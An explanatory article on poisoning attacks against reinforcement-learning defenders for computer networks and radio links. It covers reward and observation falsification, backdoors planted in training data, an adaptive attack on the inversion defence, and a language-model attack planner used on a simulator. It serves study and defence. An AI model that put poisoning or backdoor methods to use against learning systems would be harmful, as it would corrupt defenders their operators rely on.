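# Defensive reinforcement learning against attackers who poison its training

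## What poisoning does to a system that learns by trial and error

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. After each action it receives a numerical score rather than the correct answer, and it gradually comes to favour actions that scored well. Armed forces and their research agencies study these systems for defensive work in which conditions change faster than people can rewrite the rules. Examples include isolating infected machines on a computer network, keeping a radio link open under jamming, and choosing how a radar transmits. In such work, an enemy may be able to reach the data the system learns from. Poisoning means corrupting that data, usually to teach the system the wrong behaviour.

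An attacker can outwit a defender that follows fixed rules, but if the defender learns, the attacker can also influence what it learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Cyber-Security* (Abraham, de Vel and Montague, 2018), a scoping study for an Australian Department of Defence project, describes adaptability as both the reason to want machine learning and the vulnerability that a state-sponsored attacker could exploit.

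### The learning rule

Researchers call the learning system the agent and everything it interacts with the environment. At each step the agent observes a state, written s. For a network defender, the state might list which machines an intruder has infected and which links are up. The agent takes an action a, such as isolating one machine, and receives a reward r. The environment then moves to a new state s′. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

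Some actions pay off only later, so the agent aims for the largest discounted return, which is the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away has about a third of the weight of an immediate one. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted return if the agent takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterward. An agent with exact Q values could act optimally by picking the action with the highest value in each state.

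It starts without knowing them. Q-learning, a standard algorithm from 1989, keeps an estimate for each pair of state and action and corrects one estimate after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the new state. The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate from the latest step and the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. When there are too many states for a table, a neural network computes the estimates, and the method is called deep reinforcement learning.

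### One false reward, and then another

An agent might estimate an action's value at Q = 0.5, with a learning rate of 0.1 and no future reward to follow. A true reward of +1 changes the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. If an attacker flips the sign so that the agent receives −1, the estimate becomes 0.5 + 0.1 × (−1 − 0.5) = 0.35. The false reward lowers the estimate by 0.15, while the true reward would have raised it by only 0.05, because the false reward is further from what the agent expected.

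Three uncorrupted rewards for that action would bring the estimate back above 0.5, but the agent receives them only if it keeps choosing the action. Suppose a second action in the same state always gives a reward of 0.4, and the agent has estimated that correctly. The flip makes the agent switch its preference from the first action to the second, whose reward is less than half as large, and it can discover the mistake only by trying the first action again.

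Learning agents explore, commonly by acting at random a small share of the time. If that share is 10 per cent and there are two actions, this agent returns to the better action about once in 20 visits. One honest reward then raises the estimate to 0.415 and restores the correct ranking of the two actions. But an attacker who is still present can flip that reward too. The estimate then drops to 0.215, and the agent needs three honest samples, or about 60 visits, to recover. In total, two falsified rewards cause about 80 visits of mostly wrong behaviour.

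When a system learns from a fixed collection of labelled pictures, a false label does not change which pictures come next. In reinforcement learning, false feedback can change how the agent acts and therefore what data it sees next. Errors also spread between states, because the update for any state includes the estimated value of the state that follows. A false value in one state therefore affects the estimates for all the states that lead to it. Huang, Huang and Zhu (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*, review a result showing that an attacker who falsifies the reward in a single state can alter what the agent learns to do in many others.

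According to the same review, the values an agent finally learns under Q-learning differ from the true ones by at most the size of the falsification divided by 1 − γ. Huang and colleagues read this as a kind of stability, because a tiny falsification cannot produce an unlimited shift. But the bound grows as γ approaches 1, allowing a tenfold magnification at 0.9 and a hundredfold at 0.99. Even a small shift can change the policy when two actions are nearly equal in value, because the policy depends only on which action ranks highest.

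Some agents learn a model that predicts how the environment will respond, then use it to plan. Errors can also grow within these predictions, because each predicted step builds on the one before. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) warns that even subtle deviations in such a model can cascade into large errors in long-term decisions.

### What an attacker can reach

Each step leaves a record of the state, the action, the reward and the next state, and there are attacks on every part of it. Falsifying rewards is the most direct method and has drawn the most research. An attacker can also falsify observations, so that an infected machine appears clean, or jam a sensor so that no observation arrives. In 2021 Huang and colleagues found very little work on jamming as an attack on the learning itself, even though jamming is common against networked systems.

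An attacker can tamper with an agent's action while the command is in transit. If the agent orders one machine isolated and an intruder diverts the order to another, the agent credits the outcome to isolating the first machine, which never happened. An attacker may also change the transitions, meaning how the environment responds to an action. The agent's sensor readings are still accurate, but they describe an environment the attacker has altered. One study in the same review found that altering a small number of transition probabilities could be enough to teach an agent the attacker's chosen policy.

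Attackers can also poison stored data. Many agents keep a memory of past steps and relearn from it, and some learn only from recordings. In 2019 work that Huang and colleagues also describe, Ma and colleagues treated the rewriting of stored rewards as an optimisation problem, in which the attacker looks for the smallest total change that makes the attacker's policy look best by a set margin. In their vehicle-control example, slight changes to the recorded rewards sent the vehicle to a position the attacker chose.

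Lists of these targets differ slightly. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts earlier work into attacks on rewards, actions, transitions and stored batches. The survey by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds the policy itself, which an intruder might edit directly. Preventing such edits requires ordinary computer security more than a better learning rule. An attacker who works only through the data is harder to defend against, and *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* treats this as the more realistic threat.

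### What the attacker wants

An attacker's least ambitious aim is to delay learning. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues (2018) found in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* that flipping the signs of selected rewards only slowed their network defender's progress towards the best actions. Delay can still matter to a defender that has to relearn during an attack. An attacker may also want the agent to perform badly, without caring how.

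Teaching the agent a chosen policy is harder, because the attacker must make that policy's actions look best in every state the agent will meet while following it. An attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A test without the trigger can therefore look normal. In *UNIDOOR* (2025), the attacker occasionally alters a single recorded step, inserting the trigger into the state and setting the reward according to whether the action matches the desired one. At a fixed frequency, the attacker also replaces the action, so that the agent sees the trigger paired with both the desired action and other actions.

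Poisoning corrupts what a system learns, whereas evasion fools a finished system by altering its inputs. Older papers call these causative and exploratory attacks, respectively. Abraham and colleagues give an example of each from VirusTotal, an online service that runs files through dozens of antivirus scanners. Hacker groups used the service to practise evasion, editing their malware line by line until the scanners stopped detecting it. Separately, an antivirus company was believed to have submitted harmless system files labelled as malicious. Rival firms trained their scanners on those samples, and the scanners began flagging legitimate files. These scanners were classifiers and did not learn by reinforcement, but the same distinction applies to systems that do. An evasion attack needs a fresh altered input every time, whereas the effect of poisoning can last after the attacker loses access.

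The US standards institute, NIST (2025), notes in its taxonomy of attacks that backdoors require control over both the training data and the later inputs, since the trigger has to be planted during training and then shown to the trained system.

### How much the attacker knows and can spend

A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the target, including its training data and internal design. A black-box attack assumes little or none, perhaps only the ability to submit inputs and watch the responses. Few real enemies have white-box access to a military system, but NIST explains that studying such attacks tests a defence against the worst case. Secrecy is also weak protection, because an attacker can observe the target, train a surrogate model to imitate it, plan the attack on the surrogate and hope that it works on the target too. Abraham and colleagues cite experiments in which both white-box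 and black-box evasion attacks worked against deep reinforcement learning, though the attacks were weaker when the attacker knew less.

Any guarantee of protection must also specify a corruption budget, the limit on how much the attacker can change. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026), which studies models that learn a long series of tasks, measures this budget by how many tasks the attacker can poison and how large each corruption can be. It also distinguishes attacks that push the data in one direction from attacks that make it noisier. This difference matters because a defence that averages out noise may do nothing against a steady push.

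How much an attacker must alter the rewards depends partly on the environment. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who knows the environment, watches every step and wants the agent to follow a particular policy. The attacker can limit the changes by falsifying the reward only when the agent departs from that policy. Once the policy looks best, a competent learner departs from it less and less often, so the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of training episodes.

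This works only if some consistent set of false rewards can make the attacker's chosen policy look best. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues study environments in which rewards and transitions depend linearly on features of the state and action. If the attacker's preferred action shares its features with the alternatives, false rewards that make the alternatives look worse also make the preferred action look worse. Solving a single optimisation problem shows whether an attacker can poison a given environment with little tampering, or whether the tampering needed must grow in proportion to running time. In the second group of environments, even a standard learner with no defence is hard to poison in this way.

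They also built linear approximations of more complicated deep-learning environments, and the test correctly distinguished the vulnerable ones from the robust ones. The proof does not extend to the original environments and covers only falsified rewards. Still, it suggests that the way designers represent the task partly determines how secure a defender is, before anyone adds a countermeasure.

### Keep learning, or freeze

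Huang and colleagues divide the life of a learning defender into training, testing and execution. If the system stops learning before execution, false reports can no longer change its policy. But a backdoor from training stays in place, and an attacker who falsifies the data during testing can make a bad policy pass inspection. The system also remains open to evasion.

Its main drawback is that it goes stale. Networks gain new machines and users, and attackers change their methods. *Adapting Under Fire* (2025) trains an agent to choose how to update network-security classifiers under this kind of drift. As training went on, the agent less often let a classifier label new data with its own guesses. It came to favour online learning, which updates on data as they arrive, and active learning, which obtains the true labels of selected examples. Keeping up with changing attackers therefore required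 new information from outside, which attackers may be able to influence once the system is in use.

The network defender that Han and colleagues studied continues to gather data and update its model while in use, which is why they considered poisoning a threat to it. An attacker who can see how such a model responds and choose the next corruption accordingly has an advantage over one who corrupts a dataset once. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) call the first approach dynamic poisoning and the second static poisoning. The dynamic attacker's task is mathematically a reinforcement learning problem, in which the state is the victim's current parameters and each action is a piece of poisoned data. Retraining at intervals does not stop a dynamic attacker, who can adapt between rounds.

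The learning rate α in the Q update affects both how far a false reward misleads the agent and how quickly the agent adapts to a real change. Turning a reward of +1 into −1 shifts the estimate by 0.2 at α = 0.1, but by only 0.02 at α = 0.01. The slower learner also takes longer to adapt. Suppose the enemy changes tactics and an action that used to earn +1 now truly earns −1. Starting from an estimate of 1, the faster learner needs 7 updates before the estimate turns negative, and the slower one needs 69. No choice of α removes the difficulty, including α = 0, which freezes learning, because a run of false reports and a real change in the world can look identical to the agent. Telling them apart requires something else, such as a trusted sensor or a known limit on what the attacker can alter.

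Bose and colleagues make the compromise explicit by choosing a learning algorithm's settings to minimise its ordinary error plus a weight times an upper bound on its error under the worst dynamic attack. A large weight gives more protection but reduces clean performance, which is how well the system does when nobody attacks. They were able to compute the bound for estimating an average and for simple linear classifiers, both much simpler than a deep reinforcement learning agent defending a network.

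Most defences for larger systems come without such a bound, and NIST describes the field's mitigations as largely empirical, adopted because they appear to work. So it matters how each one was tested. Some defences work only if the defender knows the attacker's budget or has clean data to compare against, and in practice it may have neither. Abraham and colleagues observed that most proposed defences had been tested only against weak attacks, from an opponent unaware that a defence existed. They cite one study that defeated ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs. Those methods were defences against evasion, but the same doubt applies to any poisoning defence whose designers did not optimise an attacker against it.

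Three questions therefore apply to each case below. What must the defender know for the protection to work? Did anyone optimise the attacker against the finished defence? How much does the defence reduce performance when nobody is attacking?

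## A network defender trained on falsified reports

In 2018 and 2019, researchers from the University of Melbourne and Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group published two studies of a learning agent that defends a computer network. They trained the agent on unaltered data, let an attacker falsify it, and then tried to undo the damage. The networks were small, but the studies describe the attack and the defence step by step, so readers can check the reasoning as well as the results.

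### The network and the unpoisoned agent

Han and colleagues built the 2018 network in an emulator, with 32 nodes and 48 links. One node held the critical server, and the agent could move the server to either of two other nodes. The attacker held three nodes from the start and spread from neighbour to neighbour towards the server, using a fixed rule to choose which node to infect next.

The network was software-defined, so a central controller could monitor and reconfigure all of it through software. The agent worked through this controller. It observed a list of 80 ones and zeros, one for each node (infected or clean) and one for each link (on or off). Han and colleagues assumed a detection system that caught 90 per cent of infections and raised no false alarms until the attacker interfered. They did not study how to detect infections.

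At each step the agent chose one of 68 actions. It could isolate and patch a node, reconnect a node, move the server, or do nothing. The reward depended on whether the server was safe, how many nodes were infected, and how many could still reach the server. Moving the server lowered the reward, as did invalid actions such as isolating a node twice. The agent could not score well by isolating every node, because isolated nodes could not reach the server.

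Han and colleagues trained two kinds of agent. A Double Deep Q-Network (DDQN) is a form of deep Q-learning that uses one neural network to pick the best next action and another to estimate its value, which makes it less prone to overrating actions. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic (A3C) explores in several parallel threads and learns a policy directly, along with an estimate of each state's value. Without poisoning, the DDQN agent isolated four nodes and preserved 21, keeping them clean and able to reach the server. The A3C agent isolated a slightly different set of four and preserved 20.

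### False rewards and false reports

In the reward attack, the attacker could flip the sign of up to 5 per cent of the rewards. It used white-box access to the DDQN agent to find the flips that would most increase the agent's training error. The attack raised the error and delayed learning, sometimes for a long time, but the agent still learned the best actions. At least 95 per cent of its rewards were unaltered, which probably gave it enough evidence to recover.

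The other attack falsified the state. After each step, the attacker made one infected node look clean (a false negative) and one clean node look infected (a false positive). To choose these nodes, it found the action that the agent currently rated best in the new state, tried changing each node's entry in turn, and kept the two changes that most reduced that action's value. Against A3C, it used the action's probability instead of its value. The average number of preserved nodes fell from 21 to 3.3 for DDQN and from 20 to 4.9 for A3C.

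These results do not prove that false observations are inherently worse than false rewards, because the attacker who falsified rewards altered only 5 per cent of the agent's records, while the one who falsified observations altered all of them. Han and colleagues also tried falsifying the state only in the first three steps of each training episode, and the attack was weaker but still effective. Three steps is still a large share of an episode, since the best defence took only four isolations, and those steps probably include most of the decisions that matter.

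An attacker is unlikely to control the reports from every node. Han and colleagues therefore counted which nodes the unlimited attack chose most often, then limited the attacker to two nodes for false positives and two for false negatives. Against DDQN, the two nodes it could hide were among the three it had held from the start, so it only had to suppress alarms on machines it already controlled and trigger false ones on two others. The limits weakened the attack, but the agent still preserved fewer than half as many nodes as it did without poisoning.

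Hiding the model from the attacker gave little protection. In the black-box tests, the attacker chose the false entries using surrogate models trained with a different number of layers from the target or with the other algorithm. These attacks were only slightly less effective than the white-box ones. However, the tests still relied on some white-box information, because the lists of permitted nodes came from the earlier white-box runs.

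An attacker who knew the sequence of actions the agent would eventually settle on did even more damage, especially to DDQN. Pushing the agent away from the right action worked better than steering it towards a particular wrong one.

### A small bonus for good actions

The first countermeasure changed the rewards but left the false reports unchanged. The defender raised each positive reward by 5 per cent, up to a maximum of 1, if the agent had chosen the action deliberately rather than at random to explore. A reward of 0.60 became 0.63. Han and colleagues reasoned that the agent's favourite action is probably still the right one when poisoning begins, so a small bonus would offset the attacker's effort to discourage it.

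They tested this on the DDQN agent against the white-box attacker with limited nodes, and training became much less vulnerable. Without an attack, the bonus could delay learning but did not stop the agent from finding the best actions. They described the results as preliminary and left testing against attackers who know about the defence for future work.

If the agent's preferred action is already wrong but earns a positive reward, the bonus strengthens the mistake.

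### A larger network that the attacker sees only in part

The follow-up study by Han, Hubczenko and colleagues (2019), *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability in Autonomous Computer Network Defence*, used a network of 100 nodes and 172 links. The defender still saw the whole network. The attacker saw either 34 nodes and 46 links or 51 nodes and 80 links, and could spread only along links it knew about. Without poisoning, the best defence preserved 92 nodes against the attacker with the smaller view and 82 against the one with the larger view.

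The study gives the reward in full. The agent receives −1 if the server falls or the action is invalid. Otherwise, the reward at step t is

rₜ = 1 − α(Uₜ/N)βᵗ − Cₜ r_c βᵗ − m

Here Uₜ is the number of nodes that cannot reach the server, N is the total number of nodes, and Cₜ is the number of new infections, each with a penalty r_c. The last term, m, is the penalty for moving the server and is zero if the server does not move. The constants α and β are at least 1. If β is greater than 1, losses count for more as the episode goes on, so the agent has a reason to finish quickly. With both constants at 1, a step that leaves eight nodes cut off and brings no new infections has a reward of 0.92.

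The attacker trained a surrogate DDQN agent on the part of the network it could see, and used that agent to poison both DDQN and A3C defenders. The attacker could raise false alarms at four, six or eight chosen nodes and hide infections at two. At each step it could add one or two false reports of each kind. In preliminary tests, Han and colleagues also tried tampering with rewards, changing the state at random and choosing false states that minimised the defender's reward. None of these worked as well as attacking the value of the best action.

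The attack was generally stronger when the attacker saw 51 nodes, because a surrogate trained on more of the network resembles the target more closely. It was weaker when the attacker had fewer nodes to choose from. With six nodes available for false alarms, one false report of each kind per step did more damage than two. Han and colleagues suggest this was because the slower attack poisoned more of the training steps.

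The 5 per cent bonus did not work well in this network. Han and colleagues do not analyse the failure at length, but the bonus may have been too small to offset the false reports. It can add at most about 0.05 to the reward in the Q-learning update. If a false report lowers the estimated value of the next state by 0.2 and γ is 0.9, the discounted value falls by 0.18, nearly four times the largest possible bonus.

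### Reversing the falsification

The new countermeasure, called the inversion defence, tries to correct the state itself. The attacker picked its false entries because they lowered the value of the agent's best action. The defender therefore looks for changes that raise that value again, on the assumption that these are likely to be the false entries in reverse. For a DDQN agent, it works as follows:

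1. The defender receives a record in which the new state may contain false entries.
2. It uses its own value network to find the action that looks best in the reported state. This is its preferred action.
3. It goes through every node in the network. If the report lists the node as infected, the defender tries "clean", and if the report lists it as clean, the defender tries "infected". Each time it recalculates the value of the preferred action and then restores the entry.
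4. From the nodes reported as infected, it selects the changes that give the highest values, up to its estimate of how many false alarms the attacker adds per step. It does the same for the nodes reported as clean.
5. It makes the selected changes and trains on the corrected record, either alone or together with the original.

For A3C, the defender uses the probability of the preferred action in place of its value.

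A network of four nodes shows how this can succeed. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) Nodes A and B are infected, and C and D are clean. A lies on the route to the server, so the best action is to isolate A. The attacker makes A look clean and C look infected. In the false report, isolating A has a lower value than before, 0.45, but is still the best action. The defender assumes one false report of each kind and tries each change:

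| Change to the report | Value of isolating A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.45 |
| B from infected to clean | 0.40 |
| C from infected to clean | 0.60 |
| A from clean to infected | 0.70 |
| D from clean to infected | 0.35 |

Changing C gives a higher value than changing the other node reported as infected, and changing A gives a higher value than changing the other node reported as clean. The defender makes both changes and recovers the true state.

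Han and colleagues tested the defence against their strongest attack, in which the attacker saw 51 nodes, could raise false alarms at eight of them, and added two false reports of each kind per step. The defence cut the share of runs in which the attacker captured the critical server from almost 100 per cent to less than 30 per cent on average. The defender had no information about which nodes the attacker could see or falsify, but it needed an estimate of the number of false reports per step. The defence still worked when that estimate was off by one in either direction.

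The main drawback is slower training, even when nobody attacks. The attacker had to check at most ten nodes per step, but the defender had to check all 100, and Han and colleagues report that this slowed training significantly. They proposed checking only the most important nodes in future.

The defence otherwise performed well when Han and colleagues ran it with no attacker present while the defender assumed two false reports of each kind. In most cases the agent still learned the best actions, and the DDQN agents that fell short preserved only one node fewer.

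The published procedure ranks the possible changes against one another but does not appear to check whether the best one improves on the original report. If it does not, the defender was altering honest reports throughout training, with surprisingly little effect. That would fit the preliminary finding that random changes to the state did less damage than targeted ones. The agent seems to tolerate some wrong entries, as long as they do not consistently count against its best action.

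### When the preferred action is already wrong

The inversion defence has a logical gap that Han and colleagues do not discuss. In step 2, the defender chooses its preferred action based on the reported state, which the attacker may already have falsified. If the false report has changed which action looks best, the defender will search for evidence in favour of the wrong action. This criticism comes from analysing their published procedure, not from an experiment.

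In the four-node example, suppose the false alarm at C makes isolating C look best, with a value of 0.50 against 0.45 for isolating A. The defender looks for changes that raise the value of isolating C. Among the nodes reported as infected, changing C to clean would reduce that value to 0.10, since there would be no reason to isolate it. Changing B to clean might raise it to 0.60, because C would then be the only infection. Among the nodes reported as clean, suppose marking A as infected gives 0.30 and marking D as infected gives 0.40. The defender changes B and D.

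The corrected record lists C and D as infected and A and B as clean, which is wrong about all four nodes. The attacker's report was wrong about only two, so in this case the defence adds errors to the agent's training data.

The correction is most reliable when the attack has lowered the value of the best action but left it ranked first. This seems to have happened often enough in the experiments to help, since the defence prevented most server captures. That may be partly because the attacker searched for the false report that most reduced the right action's value, and did not try to make any particular wrong action look better. Successful corrections early in training may also have helped the agent keep the right preferences later.

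Han and colleagues measured only how each run ended, so it is unclear how often the defender began its search from the wrong action. This would be simple to test because an emulator keeps the true state of every node. For each record, researchers could compare the defender's preferred action under the true state with its preferred action under the false report.

The 2019 attacker used the same method whether or not the inversion defence was running. An adaptive attacker could simulate the correction before choosing what to falsify. With eight nodes available for false alarms, two for hidden infections and two false reports of each kind per step, there are at most 28 combinations. Simulating the defender's search takes about 100 value calculations per combination, or 2,800 in total, which requires little computation with a small neural network. An attacker who sees only half the defended network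 would have to use an imperfect surrogate, and might fail. No one tried this adaptive attack, so the figure of less than 30 per cent applies only to an attacker who does not respond to the defence.

### Later poisoning tests

Borchjes, Nyirenda and Leenen (2023), in *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Security in Software Defined Networks*, applied the state-falsification attack to another emulated network with 32 hosts and 48 links. Their attacker was a learning agent too, with a full view of the network and white-box access to the defender. In one match-up, a DDQN agent attacked and a newer algorithm called N2D defended. N2D starts with a memory-based method that learns quickly and gradually hands over to a deep Q-network. In the other match-up, the two algorithms swapped roles. Each setting had ten games:

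| Defender | Maximum turns | Defender's wins without poisoning | Defender's wins with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| N2D | 5,000 | 7 | 8 |
| N2D | 50,000 | 6 | 6 |
| N2D | 500,000 | 3 | 3 |
| DDQN | 5,000 | 7 | 7 |
| DDQN | 50,000 | 3 | 1 |
| DDQN | 500,000 | 5 | 1 |

Borchjes and colleagues conclude that the algorithms can still defend the network according to their strengths. That seems too favorable to DDQN, which won eight of its 20 longer games without poisoning and only two with it. However, ten games per setting are too few to rule out chance, and the DDQN and N2D defenders faced different attackers. The tables also give the same turn counts in both match-ups for the shortest poisoned games, which looks like a copying error.

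An attacker may be able to mislead a defender without changing any records. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes a defender trained on a network of ten nodes. The defender could isolate a suspicious host or move it to an existing or new network, and it received the highest reward for trapping the intruder in a decoy network. It performed acceptably against an intruder who stole data in a known way, but its performance fell significantly when the intruder mixed in actions resembling those of ordinary users. The paper presents this as an example of poisoning, although the description would also fit a trained defender encountering unfamiliar behaviour.

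The observations in that case could all be accurate, so a defence that looks for false entries would have nothing to correct. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (Molina-Markham, Miniter and colleagues, 2021) presents a software framework in which researchers can simulate this and other poisoning and evasion attacks.

### Attacks on defenders in the CAGE simulators

Much of the recent work on learned network defence uses the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions built on a simulator called CybORG. In the fourth challenge, a team of agents defends a simulated company network against a scripted intruder. The main recent attacks on these defenders target policies after training. There seems to be no poisoning test comparable to the Australian ones, but the attacks on trained defenders show how much results can depend on the choice of attacker.

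In *Trident*, Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to plan attacks on four CAGE 4 defenders. The model reads a summary of earlier attacks and writes a strategy, which another model turns into a program. The program runs against the defender, and the result becomes the planner's training reward. The planner cannot see which machines are decoys, but it learned to avoid them. It reduced the defenders' returns by 628 per cent on average compared with the standard scripted intruder. Returns in this benchmark are normally negative, so the defenders lost roughly seven times as many points.

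A simpler attacker did almost as much damage. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) adjusted the standard intruder by hand instead of training it. They made it seize machines faster, return more often to machines it already held, and spend more time on the actions that lose the defender points. The losses of two leading defenders grew about sixfold. Part of the damage in *Trident* may therefore come from a more aggressive intruder rather than from weaknesses that only an optimised attacker could find.

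Defenders can also fail when an intruder changes its route. McFadden, Foley and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 66 papers on deep reinforcement learning for security, ran tests in a small version of an earlier CAGE challenge. A defender trained against an intruder who heads straight for the critical server scored −19.0 against that intruder and −104.1 against one who wanders through the whole network. A defender trained against both scored −40.2 and −79.2. Variety in training helped against the unfamiliar intruder, but it more than doubled the losses against the direct one. (Training against a whole population of attackers comes up again in a later section.)

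In another simulator, *The MAL Simulator* (2026), an attacker trained by reinforcement learning significantly reduced the returns of every defender tested, possibly because it favoured a path with fewer steps visible to the defenders. A natural next step would be to test the inversion defence against an attacker of this kind that can also choose which reports to falsify.

A poisoning test in CAGE 4 requires many training runs. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP, one of the leading defenders, three times with a repaired version of its published recipe, changing only the random seed. The final scores ranged from −189.97 to −316.72, even though no attacker had interfered with the data. A researcher who compared one clean run with one poisoned run could easily mistake variation between seeds for the effect of poisoning.

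The score can also be misleading. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine restored, even if it discards the order because the agent is still busy. These deductions make up 41.4 per cent of KEEP's losses under standard conditions. An attacker who raises false alarms could lower the score by provoking more restore orders, even if the intruder gains nothing.

### Training inside the network

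Poisoning matters most when a defender learns in the network it protects. In *FOE-Dreamer*, Du and Kiekintveld (2026) trained a defender this way for three days in an emulated company network with eight hosts, real software and simulated users. The defender learns a model of how the network responds, then practices mostly inside that model. Its losses were about half those of two standard algorithms. The study explicitly excludes poisoning and attackers who retrain against the defender, and its two intruders follow fixed scripts.

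The defender's design appears to leave several ways to poison its training, though nobody has tested them. An episode lasts a little over eight minutes, so about 520 fit into three days if they run one after another. Falsifying five of them would corrupt about 1 per cent of the defender's experience, and the learned model could magnify the errors.

An attacker could also mislead the defender through its behaviour during training. The defender learns to distinguish between two scripted intruders and respond accordingly. One leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, and the other may continue if the target is valuable. A real attacker could flee from decoys throughout training, so that the defender learns that decoys are enough, and then start ignoring them.

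The defender's reward includes penalties for infections, although the defender cannot see directly whether a machine is infected. The researchers can calculate these penalties because they run the intruder. In a real network, the reward would have to come from some kind of detection, so an attacker who suppressed an alert could falsify both the observation and the reward. McFadden and colleagues list continued access to the true state for calculating rewards among the assumptions that may fail outside the laboratory.

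Some newer defences restrict what the agent may do rather than correcting what it learns. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a gate that can block disruptive actions, and proves that the gate never increases the rate of disruptive responses to false alarms under normal conditions. The paper notes that this proof is not a worst-case guarantee against poisoning or arbitrary manipulation of the monitoring data.

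Other work protects the detector. In *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, Høyheim, Eckhoff and Grov (2026) of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment planted backdoors in a neural network for intrusion detection, then looked for the internal connections that the trigger activates. They report promising results in finding and removing the backdoors. They do not present their model as a reinforcement learning agent, but a detector like it could supply the reports from which such an agent learns. A backdoor in that detector could produce the false negatives that Han and colleagues studied. Removing the backdoor would not stop attackers from suppressing alerts on a machine they already control.

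## A radio that feeds a jammer misleading training data

In the network studies, attackers poisoned the defender's training, but a radio defender can also poison a jammer's training, because a jammer that learns must train on signals the defender sends.

### Foil over Hamburg

Air Marshal Sir Frederick Sowrey, in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), defined electronic warfare as exploiting the electromagnetic spectrum and denying its use to the enemy. It moves in cycles in which one side fields a radar or a radio link, the other finds a countermeasure to defeat it, and the first side then looks for a counter-countermeasure.

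One cycle began in July 1943, when British bombers attacking Hamburg dropped strips of aluminium foil, code-named Window. The strips returned echoes like those of aircraft, so German radar operators could no longer pick out the bombers. According to the RAF Museum's catalogue entry *Bundle of Window*, the RAF had held the foil back for fear that the Luftwaffe would copy it. German planners had considered the same idea and abandoned it for the same reason.

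British losses fell sharply, but only briefly. German engineers modified their Würzburg radars to use the Doppler effect, distinguishing fast aircraft from drifting foil by the larger frequency shift in their echoes. The Luftwaffe also overhauled its tactics and introduced other equipment, and by early 1944 British losses were higher than ever. Squadron Leader Rob O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute…*, attributes much of the German recovery to tracking the signals from the bombers' own navigation and jamming equipment. The RAF regained the initiative from April 1944, helped by a dedicated jamming force, the invasion of Europe and German fuel shortages.

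People on each side were already studying the other's transmissions, but a new device took months to build and install. A jammer with a learning algorithm can train on an enemy's transmissions and develop a new attack within minutes. The enemy can therefore choose its transmissions to mislead the jammer's training.

### How a jammer learns when to strike

Erpek, Sagduyu and Shi (2018) simulated such a contest in *Deep Learning for Launching and Mitigating Wireless Jamming Attacks*, with funding from the US Army Research Office. A radio sends packets to a receiver in short time slots over a single channel, which an unrelated transmitter also uses in bursts. At the start of each slot, the radio measures the signal strength, and a small neural network uses the ten latest measurements to classify the channel as idle or busy. If the network classifies it as idle, the radio sends one packet. The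 receiver returns a short acknowledgement when the packet arrives intact. Without a jammer, the radio sent 400 packets in 500 slots and 383 arrived, a throughput of 0.766 packets per slot.

The jammer does not know how the radio makes its decisions, and its measurements differ from the radio's because it listens from a different position. In each slot it stores its ten latest measurements and notes whether an acknowledgement follows, which it can detect without decoding. After 1,000 slots it uses 500 of these labelled examples to train a neural network to predict which transmissions will succeed, and the other 500 to test it. This is supervised learning rather than reinforcement learning, since every example comes with an answer.

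Training took 67 seconds. The jammer then transmitted only in slots where it expected a packet to get through. It missed 16 of the 383 packets that would have arrived, and it wasted power in 17 of the other 117 slots. Throughput fell to 0.050.

Simpler jammers did less damage. One that transmitted whenever the current signal strength exceeded a threshold left the radio with 0.140 packets per slot, and one that jammed half the slots at random left it with 0.383. Erpek and colleagues chose the best setting for each. Jamming every slot would block more packets but use more power and make the jammer easy to detect. Learning lets the jammer time its transmissions better. With its average power limited to 40 per cent of the maximum, the learning jammer still held throughput to 0.170 packets per slot.

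The jammer can also listen for less time. Erpek and colleagues gave it a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces synthetic examples and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The network produced 500 synthetic samples from ten real ones. If each measurement takes a second, this cuts the time needed to gather training data from 500 seconds to 33. The jammer then missed 10.7 per cent of successful packets, against 21.4 per cent when it trained on the ten real samples alone.

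### Acting wrongly on purpose

The radio defends itself by making deliberate mistakes that poison the jammer's training data. In some slots it stays silent although it classifies the channel as idle, and in others it transmits although it classifies the channel as busy. When it stays silent, the jammer records a pattern of signal strengths that normally precedes an acknowledgement but detects none, so it stores a misleading example.

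Every deliberate mistake hurts the radio's own performance, so it chooses carefully which slots to make them in. Its neural network gives each slot a score between 0 and 1, and a slot scoring below 0.25 counts as idle. The radio makes its mistakes in slots with scores close to 0 or 1, where the network is confident, because its behaviour there is the most predictable and the jammer would otherwise learn it most easily.

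The radio probably misleads the jammer mostly by staying silent. At the distances and power levels in the simulation, a packet sent on a busy channel reaches the receiver with a signal that is, on average, only about 1.7 times as strong as the noise and interference combined, and it needs to be 3 times as strong to get through. Most of these packets would therefore fail and produce no false acknowledgement.

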